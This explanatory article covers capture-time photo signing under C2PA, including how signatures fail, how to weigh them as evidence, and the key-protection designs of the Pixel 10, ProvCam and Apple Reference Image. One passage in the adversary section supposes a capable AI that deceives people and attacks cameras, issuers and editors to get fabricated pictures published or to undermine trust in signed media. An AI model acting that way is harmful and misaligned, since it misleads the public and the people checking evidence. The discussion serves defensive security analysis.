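# Capture-time content signing when devices or signing keys may be compromised

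## How a camera signs a photograph

In capture-time signing, a camera or phone cryptographically signs a photograph or video as it is taken. Anyone who later receives the file can check what kind of device made it and whether its contents have changed since. Capture-time signing gives genuine pictures a mark that should be very hard for a forger to copy, whereas a deepfake detector searches pictures for traces of forgery. *Authenticated Camera Capture*, a project page from Starling Lab at Stanford, compares the signed record to a birth certificate.

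Most cameras that sign photographs follow the same open standard, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA is a Linux Foundation project that, by its own count, brings together over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals (C2PA, 2025). Provenance means what made a file and what people or programs did to it afterwards. The public name for the technology is Content Credentials.

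Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a collapsed bridge and sends the file to a newspaper, where an editor has to decide whether to print it.

### From light to a hash

The lens projects an image of the bridge onto the sensor, a chip with millions of tiny light meters. In most cameras, each meter measures brightness through a red, green or blue filter and outputs a number. These numbers are the sensor data, which is not yet a viewable picture. Software in the camera estimates the two colours that each point did not measure, sets brightness and contrast, removes noise and compresses the result into a JPEG file. The software has therefore processed every pixel before there is a photograph to sign.

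The camera then computes a hash, which is a number of fixed length that a hash function produces from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same number. The technical specification of C2PA (2026) allows three hash functions, of which SHA-256 has the shortest output, at 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change in the input produces a completely different output. The SHA-256 hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but if "dog" is changed to "cog", the hash begins with e4c4d8f3.

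Now somebody raises the red value of one pixel in the bridge photograph from 142 to 143. No eye could see the difference, and in an uncompressed file it amounts to a single bit. Yet each of the 256 bits of the hash has about an even chance of flipping, so around 128 of them will differ. The chance that the altered file happens to keep its old hash is 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>, roughly 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>. A forger who searches on purpose for a second picture with the same hash knows no practical method better than trying candidates, and would need about 2<sup>256</sup> of them. (With a JPEG the forger has to save the file again, which changes many more bytes and ends the same way.)

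The check also fails after harmless changes. Social networks often shrink or recompress the pictures they display, and the resulting copy looks the same but has different bytes, so the hash no longer matches.

### The manifest and the signature

A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter the picture and attach a new hash. The camera therefore puts the hash in a manifest, the signed record that C2PA defines, and embeds the manifest in the file. A manifest contains assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

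Assertions are individual statements about the file. In the specification's worked example of a photograph they hold details of the camera and its GPS position, a thumbnail, and the hash of the picture. Every manifest must include a list of actions (for a new photograph, "created") and a hash that ties the manifest to the file, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The claim lists the assertions and gives a hash for each, and the camera signs the claim. In symbols, with H for the hash function, a₁ to aₙ for the assertions, and k for the signing key:

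- one assertion contains H(picture);
- claim = (H(a₁), …, H(aₙ)), with some further details about the device or program that made it;
- signature = Sign(k, claim).

One signature thus protects the whole record, because any change to the picture or to an assertion shows up as a mismatch further along.

A camera makes public-key signatures with a secret signing key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. In a toy example of RSA, one of the signature families that C2PA permits, the public key is the pair (3, 33), the signing key is 7, and the value to sign is 4. The camera raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the editor's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the signed value. If a forger had changed the value to 5, the same calculation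 would still give 4, and the check would fail.

Numbers this small are insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and then work out the secret 7. C2PA requires replacing 33 with a number at least 2,048 bits long, which is more than 600 digits, and nobody has shown a way to factor a properly chosen number of that size. Real RSA signatures also add padding and randomness. The specification also permits two kinds of elliptic-curve signature, which use different mathematics but still sign with the private key and verify with the public key.

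### Certificates and the trust list

The editor still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to a camera, because anybody can generate a key pair on a laptop and type a camera maker's name into a manifest. A certificate provides that reason. It is an issuer's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, application or organisation. C2PA uses the X.509 certificate format, which is also used for secure websites and signed PDF files.

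Certificate authorities, which issue certificates, have certificates too. These form a chain from the camera's certificate to that of the authority that signed it, and so on up to a root certificate. The camera sends every certificate except the root, which the checking software should already have. The camera's certificate does not authorize it to issue others, so a thief who takes the camera cannot use it to certify a second device.

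The trust list is the list of roots that checking software accepts. C2PA maintains one, and its *FAQs* describe how a product comes under it. The maker submits the product to a conformance and security evaluation. The issuer may also require fresh evidence from the device's hardware before issuing a certificate, which records the level of assurance the product reached. Cameras can then sign without an internet connection, using keys stored on the device. How the certificate gets onto the camera varies by maker. Under the service that Nikon (2025) announced for its Z6III, users applied for a certificate online and loaded it onto the camera themselves.

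Some tools still use an interim trust list that C2PA used before the conformance programme. The specification also lets users add their own roots or keep a private list of signers they trust. Two editors with different settings can therefore get different answers about whether the signer of the same photograph is trusted.

### What the validator checks

A validator is the software that examines a manifest and reports the result. When the editor opens the bridge photograph, the validator does the following (C2PA prescribes no particular order):

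1. It finds the latest manifest in the file and confirms that it follows the format.
2. It takes the public key from the camera's certificate and checks the signature on the claim.
3. It hashes each assertion and compares the results with the hashes in the claim.
4. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding.
5. It follows the chain of certificates to a root on the trust list, and checks that the camera's certificate was in date and that the issuer had not revoked it.

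C2PA calls a manifest Well-Formed if it follows the format, Valid if its signature also verifies under a certificate that was in date and not revoked, and Trusted if the certificate chain also ends at an accepted root.

Once the forger has altered one pixel, the picture no longer matches its hard binding. If the forger writes the new hash into the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches the claim, and correcting the claim breaks the signature. Signing the corrected claim with a home-made key makes the manifest Valid but not Trusted, because its certificate chain doesn't lead to a root that the validator accepts. To make it Trusted, the forger needs either a signing key with an accepted certificate or a genuine camera that can be made to sign the false picture.

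A cruder option is to delete the manifest. C2PA offers no protection against this, though a watermark in the picture, or a search for similar pictures in an online store of manifests, can sometimes recover the record. Otherwise, the editor has an unsigned photograph.

Legitimate editing also complicates the check. If the newspaper crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second manifest under its own signature and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history. But the new file usually no longer contains the original pixels, so a reader can't compare them with the camera's hash. The reader has to rely on the editing program, which, according to C2PA's introduction for general readers, makes that comparison when it imports the original and records the result.

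### What C2PA vouches for

The C2PA explainer states that provenance information alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". The specification's trust model concerns only the signer's identity. In a diagram of the trust model, the person looking at the picture is drawn outside the model, in dashed lines, and must decide whether the assertions are true.

For the bridge photograph, a Trusted result means that a holder of an accepted certificate signed these assertions and that the picture still matches them. The signer is normally the camera or its software. The core standard does not identify the photographer, although extensions to it can. An assertion can also be false when it is signed. Canon (2026) notes that its cameras take the date and time from their internal clocks and that neither is guaranteed to be exact. If a camera's clock is set to last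 year, the camera will sign last year's date and the signature will still verify.

C2PA claims more in its *FAQs*, which tell consumers that they can trust the data "was captured correctly" because a trusted implementation signed it, and that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptography. The second claim is wrong as it stands. An attacker could steal a signing key, or feed false data into a camera between the lens and the processor, without breaking any cryptography. C2PA describes both attacks in its own document on security considerations.

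### Cameras and phones that sign in late 2026

The Leica M11-P was the first camera to sign photographs under C2PA, as the Content Authenticity Initiative announced in *Leica Launches World’s First Camera with Content Credentials*. *These are the best C2PA cameras that add Content Credentials* (Oakley, 2026) lists other Leica models, including the M11-D, Q3 Monochrom and SL3-P, as well as Sony's a9 III and a1 II, Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and Fujifilm's X-T50 and GFX100S II. Fujifilm offers the feature free, while Canon charges for activation. After tests with Reuters, Canon began rolling out its full service in May 2026, starting with Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony extended signing to video in October 2025, initially on five models, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025).

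Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches C2PA manifests to the photographs it takes. Apple (2026) chose its own system, Reference Image, which is separate from C2PA. The iPhone 18 Pro's sensor signs its data, and Apple's servers develop that data into a reference picture that people can compare with the ordinary photograph. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* reports that users have to opt in, that the feature is missing in China at launch, and that phones in the European Union cannot yet capture such images.

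Many cameras in use still do not sign what they capture, so a missing signature is weak evidence of anything. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system. Kaye and Dixon's 2025 review for the World Privacy Forum, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, found that the absence of C2PA data can still count against a file.

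### The adversary and the people who resist it

C2PA's security document assumes that attackers do not start out with anyone's signing keys, though they may try to get them. It also excludes attacks that first break into the surrounding system, such as the computer on which a validator runs. These assumptions are ordinary for a technical standard, which cannot secure every machine that uses it. They are much harder to rely on if the attacker is a capable AI that deceives people, looks for flaws in devices and software, and can persistently target the camera, issuer and editor at the same time.

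Such an adversary might want the editor to print a signed picture of a bridge collapse that never happened, or to reject a genuine picture of one that did. It may be able to achieve the second without forging anything related to the bridge, if it can persuade enough people that signed pictures in general are worthless. C2PA lists public trust in the technology among the possible targets of attack, and warns that frequent spoofing could erode that trust even where the specification is not at fault.

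The people opposing it want to know whether the bridge fell and are prepared to help each other find out. They include the photographer, the editor, the engineers who built the camera, the staff of the certificate authority, and a stranger who filmed the same bridge from the opposite bank on a different phone.

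## What a valid signature supports, and the assumptions behind it

The validator has reported the bridge photograph as Trusted, and the editor would like to conclude that the bridge fell. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The validator did the check correctly, against an honest trust list.
2. The signing key belongs to a genuine device and has not left it.
3. The device signs only what its sensor recorded.
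4. The light came from the scene that the picture seems to show, not from a screen or a print.
5. The scene was what people say it was.

From premise 1 alone, the editor can conclude that somebody with access to an accepted key signed this file and that the protected parts have not changed since. Premise 2 adds that the signer was a particular camera, premise 3 that the camera's sensor recorded the picture, and premise 4 that a real broken structure was in front of the lens. The editor also needs premise 5 to conclude that the picture shows the collapse the newspaper wants to report.

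If an attacker makes one premise false, the conclusions before it are still supported, but the later ones are not. The later ones could still be true. For example, the bridge may well have fallen even if the photographer's camera would sign anything.

### How each premise can fail

An attack on premise 1 targets the checking software or the person reading its screen. C2PA's security document lists several. A forger can make a certificate that imitates a real one and hope that the validator compares it carelessly with the trust list. Text hidden in a manifest can run as program code on a badly written web page, which lets the forger change the result the editor sees. A simpler trick is to use lookalike letters. A Greek capital nu looks the same as a Latin N in most typefaces, so a signer called "Νikon" may not be Nikon. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan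 and colleagues (2026) add that an attacker on the editor's own computer can intercept and replace the result from a validator that worked properly.

The check can also go wrong without an attacker. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) compared two validators that had both passed C2PA's conformance programme. The test file was an AI-generated image that somebody had got a Nikon camera to sign, and Nikon had since revoked the certificate. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. In another case, an unaltered picture from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project validated in January 2025 but failed a year later.

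Golaszewski and colleagues partly blame the conformance programme, because it relies largely on makers' reports about their own products and does not examine source code. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, describe the same programme as an assurance process that helps make provenance signals robust. Two certified tools give conflicting results for the same file, which is better evidence than either description and supports the criticism.

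If premise 1 fails, the validator's report is worthless, but the editor can check the file again with another tool on another computer. Failures of the other four premises are harder to remedy because those premises concern events the editor did not see.

An attacker can break premise 2 only by copying a key out of a device or persuading an issuer to certify a key that was never in a camera. C2PA notes that a thief can then sign any file, though only as the owner of that key, until the issuer revokes the certificate and validators learn of the revocation. The editor still knows that someone with access to this key signed these exact assertions, even if the assertions are false.

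An attacker can violate premise 3 without taking the key by getting the camera to sign something else, for instance by feeding the processor false data in place of the sensor's. A genuine device that an attacker can use this way is called a signing oracle. Young and colleagues explain that this attack is hard to prevent on a personal computer. Most computers have hardware that stops a program from copying a key, but very little stops an unauthorised program from using it, and the owner can replace any program, including the one that writes manifests. Phones are better protected because Android and iOS can detect that an owner has removed the built-in restrictions and can attest that the expected signing software is running unmodified. Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results "aren't feasible" for conventional cameras that work offline, and they recommend hardware with secure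 enclaves, which are protected areas for code and keys.

If premise 3 fails, the editor can still conclude that a genuine device made the signature, but can no longer rely on the picture. The rest of the manifest also becomes doubtful. C2PA gives the example of an attacker who inserts a person's name into a camera's signing process, hoping viewers will assume the camera maker verified it.

Premise 4 fails when somebody photographs an image on a good screen. This is called recapture, and it takes no technical skill. The camera works as designed, so the editor can still conclude that a real camera recorded the light, but the light came from a screen showing a picture of a bridge.

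An attacker who targets premise 5 stages the scene, frames it misleadingly or lies about what it shows. The difficulty of staging depends on the event. Few people could stage the collapse of a full-size road bridge, but a bribe takes only two actors and an office. It is still true after such an attack that real objects, arranged as in the picture, were in front of a real camera. However, no improvement in the signature can show whether the scene was staged, misleadingly framed or falsely described. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), the event and its caption still need independent corroboration, such as a stranger's film of the bridge from the opposite bank.

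The editor needs all five premises to hold. If the editor is 95% sure of each and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. Without assuming independence, it could be as low as 75%, which is 100% minus five doubts of 5% each. A forger needs to break only one premise and will choose whichever is easiest to break for that picture.

### Integrity, authenticity and truth

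The word "authentic" has at least three meanings in discussions of signed pictures. C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. For Golaszewski and colleagues, it concerns whether the content truthfully represents real events. Using three separate words is clearer. A recording has integrity if nobody has changed it since the device signed it. It has authenticity if the device named in the manifest captured it. It is true if what people say it shows really happened.

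The claim that a file is "unchanged since signing" applies only to the bytes that the hash covers. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro but left the pixels unchanged. A certified validator, Proofmode Verify, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. The phone puts the location in an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash skips so that people can later remove private details without breaking the signature. The researchers want C2PA to protect the whole file and to handle such removals with additional signatures.

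The AI-generated image with the Nikon signature is the hard case for authenticity because a genuine camera signed the image but hadn't taken the picture. The image could pass every integrity test, since its bytes were exactly those the camera had signed.

A valid signature does not show that the story told about a photograph is true. Suppose that engineers demolish an old, empty bridge as planned. A bystander photographs the fall with a camera whose clock and GPS are correct, and sends the signed file to a newspaper with a message saying that the bridge collapsed under traffic. The camera took the picture and every assertion in the manifest is accurate, but the message is false, and no signature covers it. Posting a screenshot without a manifest instead would not have made the picture any more or less true.

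### The signature as evidence

The premises show where the argument can break, but an editor also has to decide how much a signature should change their mind. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(valid signature | genuine) / P(valid signature | fabricated)

The ratio's numerator is the probability that a genuine recording carries a valid signature, and its denominator is the same probability for a fabricated one. A signature is "valid" if the validator reports the file as Trusted. A recording is "fabricated" if it does not show what people say it shows, which includes staged scenes and photographs of screens. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that a recording is genuine by this ratio gives the odds after the check finds a valid signature.

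In a hypothetical example, the editor receives 1,000 genuine recordings and 1,000 fabricated ones, so the prior odds are even. If 20% of the genuine recordings and 2% of the fabricated ones carry a valid signature, the editor has 200 signed genuine recordings and 20 signed fabrications, so 91% of the signed recordings are genuine. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of signed fabrications.

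| Fabrications with a valid signature | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a signed recording is genuine | Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 44% |
| 2% | 10 | 91% | 45% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.22 | 18% | 89% |

A signature can be strong evidence even though most genuine recordings lack one, because its strength depends only on the ratio between how often genuine recordings have a valid signature and how often fakes do. A missing signature is much weaker evidence. In the first row, it lowers the chance that a recording is genuine only from 50% to 44%, since 80% of genuine recordings are also unsigned. If 90% of genuine recordings arrived with their signatures intact, a missing one would lower the chance to about 9%.

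The prior odds matter as much as the ratio. If a sensational picture from an unknown account has only a 1% chance of being genuine before the check, a signature with a ratio of 10 raises that to about 9%. Even a ratio of 1,000 raises it only to about 91%.

The share of signed fabrications is the sum of what gets through by every route, so better key protection alone can remove only the part that comes from stolen keys. If the 2% in the example consists of 1.9 percentage points from photographs of screens and 0.1 from stolen keys, a maker that ends key theft entirely raises the ratio from 10 to about 10.5, a difference the editor would hardly notice.

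### When a signature counts against a recording

In the last row of the table, a valid signature makes a recording less likely to be genuine. This happens whenever forgers obtain valid signatures more often than honest people do. Edelman (2009) derived the same condition for trust certifications from Bayes' rule in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, and found a real case of it.

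He studied TRUSTe, which sold trust seals to websites, using automated tests of about half a million popular sites for spam, spyware and similar abuses. His counts imply that TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Because most sites were trustworthy, most certified sites were too (94.6%, against 97.5% of the others). TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so dubious sites could easily get a valuable seal. BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter checks, did not show this pattern.

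TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. But a process can turn many applicants away and still admit a disproportionate number of bad ones. Edelman's own comparison of the rules provides a better objection, which is that TRUSTe's web privacy seal did not restrict the email and software practices his data measured. He answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also discloses that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which supplied the data.

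Edelman found that the seal became less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, although he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. He attributes the decline to some users learning slowly, which lets dishonest later members profit from the reputation that honest early members built. Camera signatures could become less reliable in the same way, because a good record in their first years would give forgers a reason to acquire them.

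Software offers a closer parallel, because its makers sign programs with keys and certificates much as cameras sign pictures. Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns*, a study of 3 million downloads, reported that 66% of malicious programs were signed, compared with 30.7% of benign ones. If a program was equally likely to be malicious or benign before its signature was checked, finding that it was signed would have lowered the chance that it was benign to 32%. The criminals had stolen certificates from real companies or deceived issuers into granting them. They also signed programs selectively, including 86% of droppers, which run first and install other malware, but only 1.5% of bots.

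The totals call for caution because more than 1.6 million programs remained unclassified, and Trend Micro counted adware and other unwanted programs as malicious even though some of their makers were real companies with properly issued certificates. But the figure for droppers, the highest in the study, includes no adware.

An honest photographer may never switch signing on, or may lose the manifest in an upload without noticing, while a forger who wants to deceive the editor will make sure the signature is there. For 90% of fabrications to be signed, forgers would need a cheap and widely known method, such as a class break, which is a single attack that works on every camera of a popular model. The newspaper could also lower the ratio itself. If it announces that it accepts only signed pictures, forgers who can't get signatures will stop sending theirs, and nearly all the fabrications that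 still arrive will be signed.

No single ratio fits all signatures. Trend Micro found 209 benign programs signed by TeamViewer and no malicious ones, while a company called Somoto had signed 5,652 malicious programs and no benign ones. The editor should likewise ask how often forgers obtain signatures from this model of camera, given its level of security. Young and colleagues recommend that validators explore ways to show that a security level is low, so that people don't rely on it too much. A model with a public, unrepaired flaw may have a ratio below 1 while the ratio for another maker's signatures is still 1,000.

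## Where the signing key is kept and what it may sign

How often forgers obtain signatures from a camera model depends largely on how the maker built it. The maker has to keep the signing key inside the device (premise 2) and stop anyone from using it to sign data the sensor didn't record (premise 3). Keeping the key inside is easier. A chip that holds a key usually receives only a hash, and the hash of a forged image of a bridge looks as random as the hash of a real one. The chip signs any hash it receives, so premise 3 depends on the hardware and software that computed the hash.

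### Roots of trust and the trusted computing base

A hardware root of trust is a component that everyone has to assume works correctly, because nothing else in the device can check it. In a phone, it normally includes a short program fixed permanently in the main chip at the factory. When the phone starts, this program checks the maker's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after, and so on up to the operating system. This procedure is called secure boot. If somebody has altered the operating system, the check fails. A mistake in the fixed program is much more serious, because no update can replace it.

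A secure element is a separate chip that holds keys and resists physical attacks such as probing or sudden changes in voltage. It signs data on request but has no command for exporting the key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of the main processor. Arm's TrustZone, the TEE in many phones, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world, whose memory the normal world cannot read. A TEE has room for large programs such as camera drivers, but that is also a weakness. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the secure world contains its own operating system, drivers and apps, and that attackers have broken into it before.

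Attestation is a signed statement by a device's hardware about which device it is and what software it runs. Suppose a certificate issuer receives a public key over the internet from what appears to be a phone. The issuer sends back a random number. If it is a phone, its hardware signs a statement containing this number, the new public key and the state of the operating system, using an attestation key that the issuer can trace to the phone's maker. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. A laptop program that imitates a phone has no attestation key, so it can't sign a valid statement. But attestation only identifies the software, which may still have flaws.

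The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the signature to be reliable. A component belongs to the TCB if a forger who controlled it could get a false picture signed. The image processor belongs because it handles the picture before signing, but the memory card does not, because changing the signed file breaks the signature. Designers try to sign as early as possible to keep the TCB small, which leaves forgers fewer places to attack.

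### Signing in the camera's firmware

In the prototypes that Starling Lab developed with Canon and Reuters, the camera's built-in software, or firmware, computes a combined hash of the pixels and the EXIF metadata, which includes details such as date and exposure. It signs the hash with a key that the factory programmed into that particular camera and appends the signature to the JPEG. Earlier workflows paired the camera with a phone, which caused Wi-Fi problems, drained batteries and added a second device to manage in a conflict zone. Signing in the camera avoids these problems and also removes the phone, with its operating system and apps, from the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that the signature's security depends on.

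Starling Lab keeps the signing keys in hardware such as Trusted Platform Modules, security chips that are common in computers, and claims that nobody can extract or clone the keys. That claim is too strong for any chip. It also matters less than it seems, because an attacker may be able to misuse a key without extracting it. The attacks that Liu and colleagues cite include one on the wires between a Trusted Platform Module and the rest of the computer.

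The firmware is a larger target than the chip because it also runs the menus, the wireless connection and the update mechanism. A flaw in any of these might let an attacker run a program that sends the chip the hash of a different picture. The AI-generated image got its Nikon signature from a genuine camera, so the forger did not need to extract the key.

The editor has to trust the camera's maker as well. Whoever controls the maker's key for firmware updates can make every camera of that model sign anything. When a factory loads a key into a camera from outside, a second copy exists at least briefly, and the factory has to destroy it.

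Unlike a phone, a camera without a connection can't regularly show an issuer what firmware it is running, even with the stronger hardware that Young and colleagues recommend for cameras.

### Signing on a phone: the Pixel 10

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe Google's design for the Pixel 10. It uses two chips, the main processor (Tensor G5) and a secure element (Titan M2):

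1. When the phone starts, each program passes on a secret that depends partly on a measurement of the next program. Altered software therefore ends up with a different secret and can't pass for the original.
2. The Pixel Camera app requests a new key pair. The Titan M2 generates it and keeps the private half.
3. The phone sends the public half to Google's certificate authority with an attestation. The attestation shows that the phone is genuine, that it started a certified version of Android, and how recently its system software received security patches. It also identifies the app that requested the key and shows that the Titan M2 created it.
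4. The certificate authority checks all this and issues a C2PA certificate for the key.
5. The photographer takes a picture. The phone processes it, the app assembles the manifest, and the Titan M2 signs.
6. The phone never uses that key again.

Google gives every Pixel picture its own key and certificate, mainly so that nobody can link a photographer's pictures to one another. The phone has to obtain the certificates in advance because it also works offline. Using a separate key for each picture also helps a little against key theft. A thief who extracted one key could sign any number of files with it, but genuine Pixel pictures never share a key, so anyone who saw two files signed with the same key would know something was wrong.

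Google announced in September 2025 that the Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, then the highest level in C2PA's conformance programme. An assurance level grades how well a product protects its signing and how good the evidence for that protection is. According to Lynch and Hanna, Level 2 requires evidence that is verifiable and hard to forge, and the programme requires that evidence to rest on a hardware root of trust. On the Pixel, the attestation in step 3 provides this evidence. Lynch and Hanna add that only Android offered what a mobile app needed to reach Level 2 at the time.

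At Level 2, the issuer gets evidence from the individual phone about what is running on it. This partly answers the complaint by Golaszewski and colleagues that the conformance programme relies on what makers report about their own products. Judging whether Google wrote that software well still depends on Google's word and on what outside researchers find.

The Titan M2 is certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, at the top grade for resistance to attack. The certification covers the chip but not Android or the camera app. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that a signed claim is only as secure as the app and operating system behind it, and that both need current patches. An attacker who takes over Android after the phone has obtained its certificates could send the Titan M2 a hash of any picture to sign. The attestation would still be accurate,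 because it describes the phone only as it was on the day the attestation was made.

Google designed the phone, the operating system, the security chip and the camera app, runs the certificate authority that vouches for them, and sits on C2PA's steering committee. If that authority certified a key that had never been in a phone, whether by mistake, under pressure or after a break-in, the phone's protections would not prevent that key from being misused.

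### Why image processing must be trusted too

A maker could have the sensor sign its own output, so that Android couldn't change the data without breaking the signature. That alone wouldn't solve most of the problem, because people look at images processed from that output, and the sensor's signature doesn't cover those images.

A 12-megapixel colour picture needs a red, a green and a blue value at each point, 36 million values in total. The sensor measures only 12 million of them, one per point, and software estimates the other 24 million from their neighbours. Later processing also changes the measured values. If r is the sensor's data and D is all this processing, the sensor can sign the hash H(r), but the editor receives the picture D(r), which can't be checked against H(r).

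The photographer could send r as well, and the editor's computer could repeat the processing and compare the results. This requires sending a much larger file and running exactly the same version of D with the same settings. Alternatively, the photographer's computer could produce a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that it had applied only permitted operations to a signed original, without revealing the original. Such proofs have been slow to produce. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, PhotoProof, a research system from 2016, took 673.5 seconds for one frame of 128 by 128 pixels. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, a 12-megapixel picture would take nearly six days. PhotoProof is old, so this is only a rough guide to how long such a proof would take now.

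The remaining option is to process the picture somewhere safe and sign the result. The processing software and the computer that runs it then belong to the trusted computing base (TCB). An attacker who controls them can replace the whole bridge in the picture. Even without an attacker, overly strong noise reduction might remove the hairline crack that explains why the bridge fell. Apple (2026) uses the term "semantic authenticity" for the requirement that the finished picture faithfully show what the sensor captured and that the public be able to verify every step between the two.

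### ProvCam: a whole camera in one package

Liu and colleagues assumed that the forger is the camera's owner, with physical access to the device and plenty of time. This forger can take over the operating system and TrustZone's secure world, replace the sensor with hardware that outputs false pictures, and change data on the wires between chips. A TEE stops only the attack on the operating system. The sensor is outside the main chip, and frames pass through ordinary memory during processing, so the forger can tamper with the picture without touching the signing software.

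ProvCam puts the sensor, image processor, video encoder, hashing circuits and signing key into one sealed camera module. The module begins a trusted recording by resetting all its hardware, so that nothing an attacker did earlier can carry over. It then blocks commands from the phone's processor, and a small controller inside the module runs the camera until the phone signals it to stop. The recording is complete only after the controller signs a hash of the finished video.

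A single frame can reach 10 megabytes before the encoder compresses it, and storing frames inside the module would take a lot of silicon. The module therefore uses the phone's ordinary, untrusted memory. It hashes each frame on the way out and again on the way back, and does not sign the video if the two hashes differ. In the first attempt, the hashes differed even without tampering, because the image processor wrote each frame row by row and the encoder read it in small blocks, which changed the order of the pixels. A small buffer that restores the order fixed this.

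The researchers also found a flaw in their first design. If a recording stopped partway through a frame, some of that frame could enter the final hash before the module had checked it. They now hash the video frame by frame and discard the last frame if it is incomplete.

Camera drivers, the programs that control the hardware, were too large to move into the module. The researchers instead recorded the roughly 6,000 commands that ordinary drivers send and had the controller replay them. Trusted videos therefore have a fixed configuration, with no choice of resolution or exposure settings. For everything else, the module works as a normal camera and signs nothing.

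The prototype ran on a development board with reprogrammable chips and recorded 720p video at 60 frames per second, with about the same throughput as an ordinary camera pipeline. It needed about 54 million extra transistors, or 0.3% of the 16 billion in a recent phone processor. Storing the frames inside the module would have taken 182 million. The design software estimated the extra power at 0.587 watts, which over an hour of recording would use about 3.5% of the battery of an iPhone 14 Pro Max.

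Liu and colleagues count about 68,000 lines of trusted code in ProvCam, most of it a standard library that the finished program only partly uses. They estimate at least 681,000 lines for an equivalent system in a TEE. Suppose, for illustration, that both systems average one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines, scattered at random. The chance of having no flaw is then e<sup>−0.68</sup>, or about 51%, for ProvCam and e<sup>−6.8</sup>, or about 0.1%, for the TEE system. Real flaws aren't scattered so evenly, but the example shows how a tenfold reduction in trusted code can raise the chance of having no exploitable flaw by much more than ten times.

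The measurements show that the pipeline works at full speed. They don't show that the device resists physical attack, because the prototype was spread over a circuit board and the sealed package existed only as a design. The researchers also exclude attackers who can open the package and probe the chips inside. They trust the manufacturer to install the keys securely and to record the right commands.

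The proposal Signing Right Away keeps the sensor and the main processor separate and secures the link between them. The link encrypts and authenticates the sensor's data and protects against the replay of old frames. A trusted execution environment (TEE) then processes the picture and signs a C2PA manifest. This would defeat a substitute sensor or tampering with the wires without requiring a new all-in-one camera module, but the TEE and its drivers would still have to be trusted.

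### Apple Reference Image

Apple put signing in the sensor and moved the trusted processing out of the phone. Apple compares this design to film, where the camera produces a negative and a laboratory develops it.

Gregory (2026) reports in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key when the factory first switches it on, and never releases the private half. Apple certifies only the public half, so the factory has no secret copy to protect or destroy. Gregory works at the human rights organisation WITNESS, helped to study possible harms for C2PA, and was briefed by Apple before the launch.

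Apple also records which sensor went into which phone. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains that the phone's security processor, the Secure Enclave, has its own key, and that Apple's servers later check that the two signatures come from parts that belong together. A genuine sensor connected to other hardware should fail this check.

Signing in the sensor would achieve little if an attacker could first use the sensor's own firmware to change the picture, so the sensor restarts through a secure boot when the photographer selects Reference mode. Apple says that in this mode the sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture and its firmware can't modify the data. The sensor does none of the usual processing. iOS receives the signed raw data and can delete it or pass it on, but can't change it without breaking the signature.

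The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. These details can't alter pixel values, as Apple points out, but a false zoom limit might still crop a picture misleadingly. The signed package also contains evidence of when the phone took the picture.

The photographer can keep this negative on the phone or have it developed. To have it developed, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers that process data for iPhones and are supposed to keep it secret even from Apple. The servers check both signatures and the pairing. They also run an AI model that scores whether the data looks like the output of an Apple sensor. Apple keeps the model's workings private. The servers then do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable and save it as a JPEG.

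Finally, Apple's servers sign the JPEG. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the signature combines RSA with ML-DSA, a newer method that should withstand quantum computers. All reference images carry the same Apple signature, as Gregory notes, which hides the phone each one came from. It also means that the editor checks only Apple's signature and relies on Apple to have checked the sensor's.

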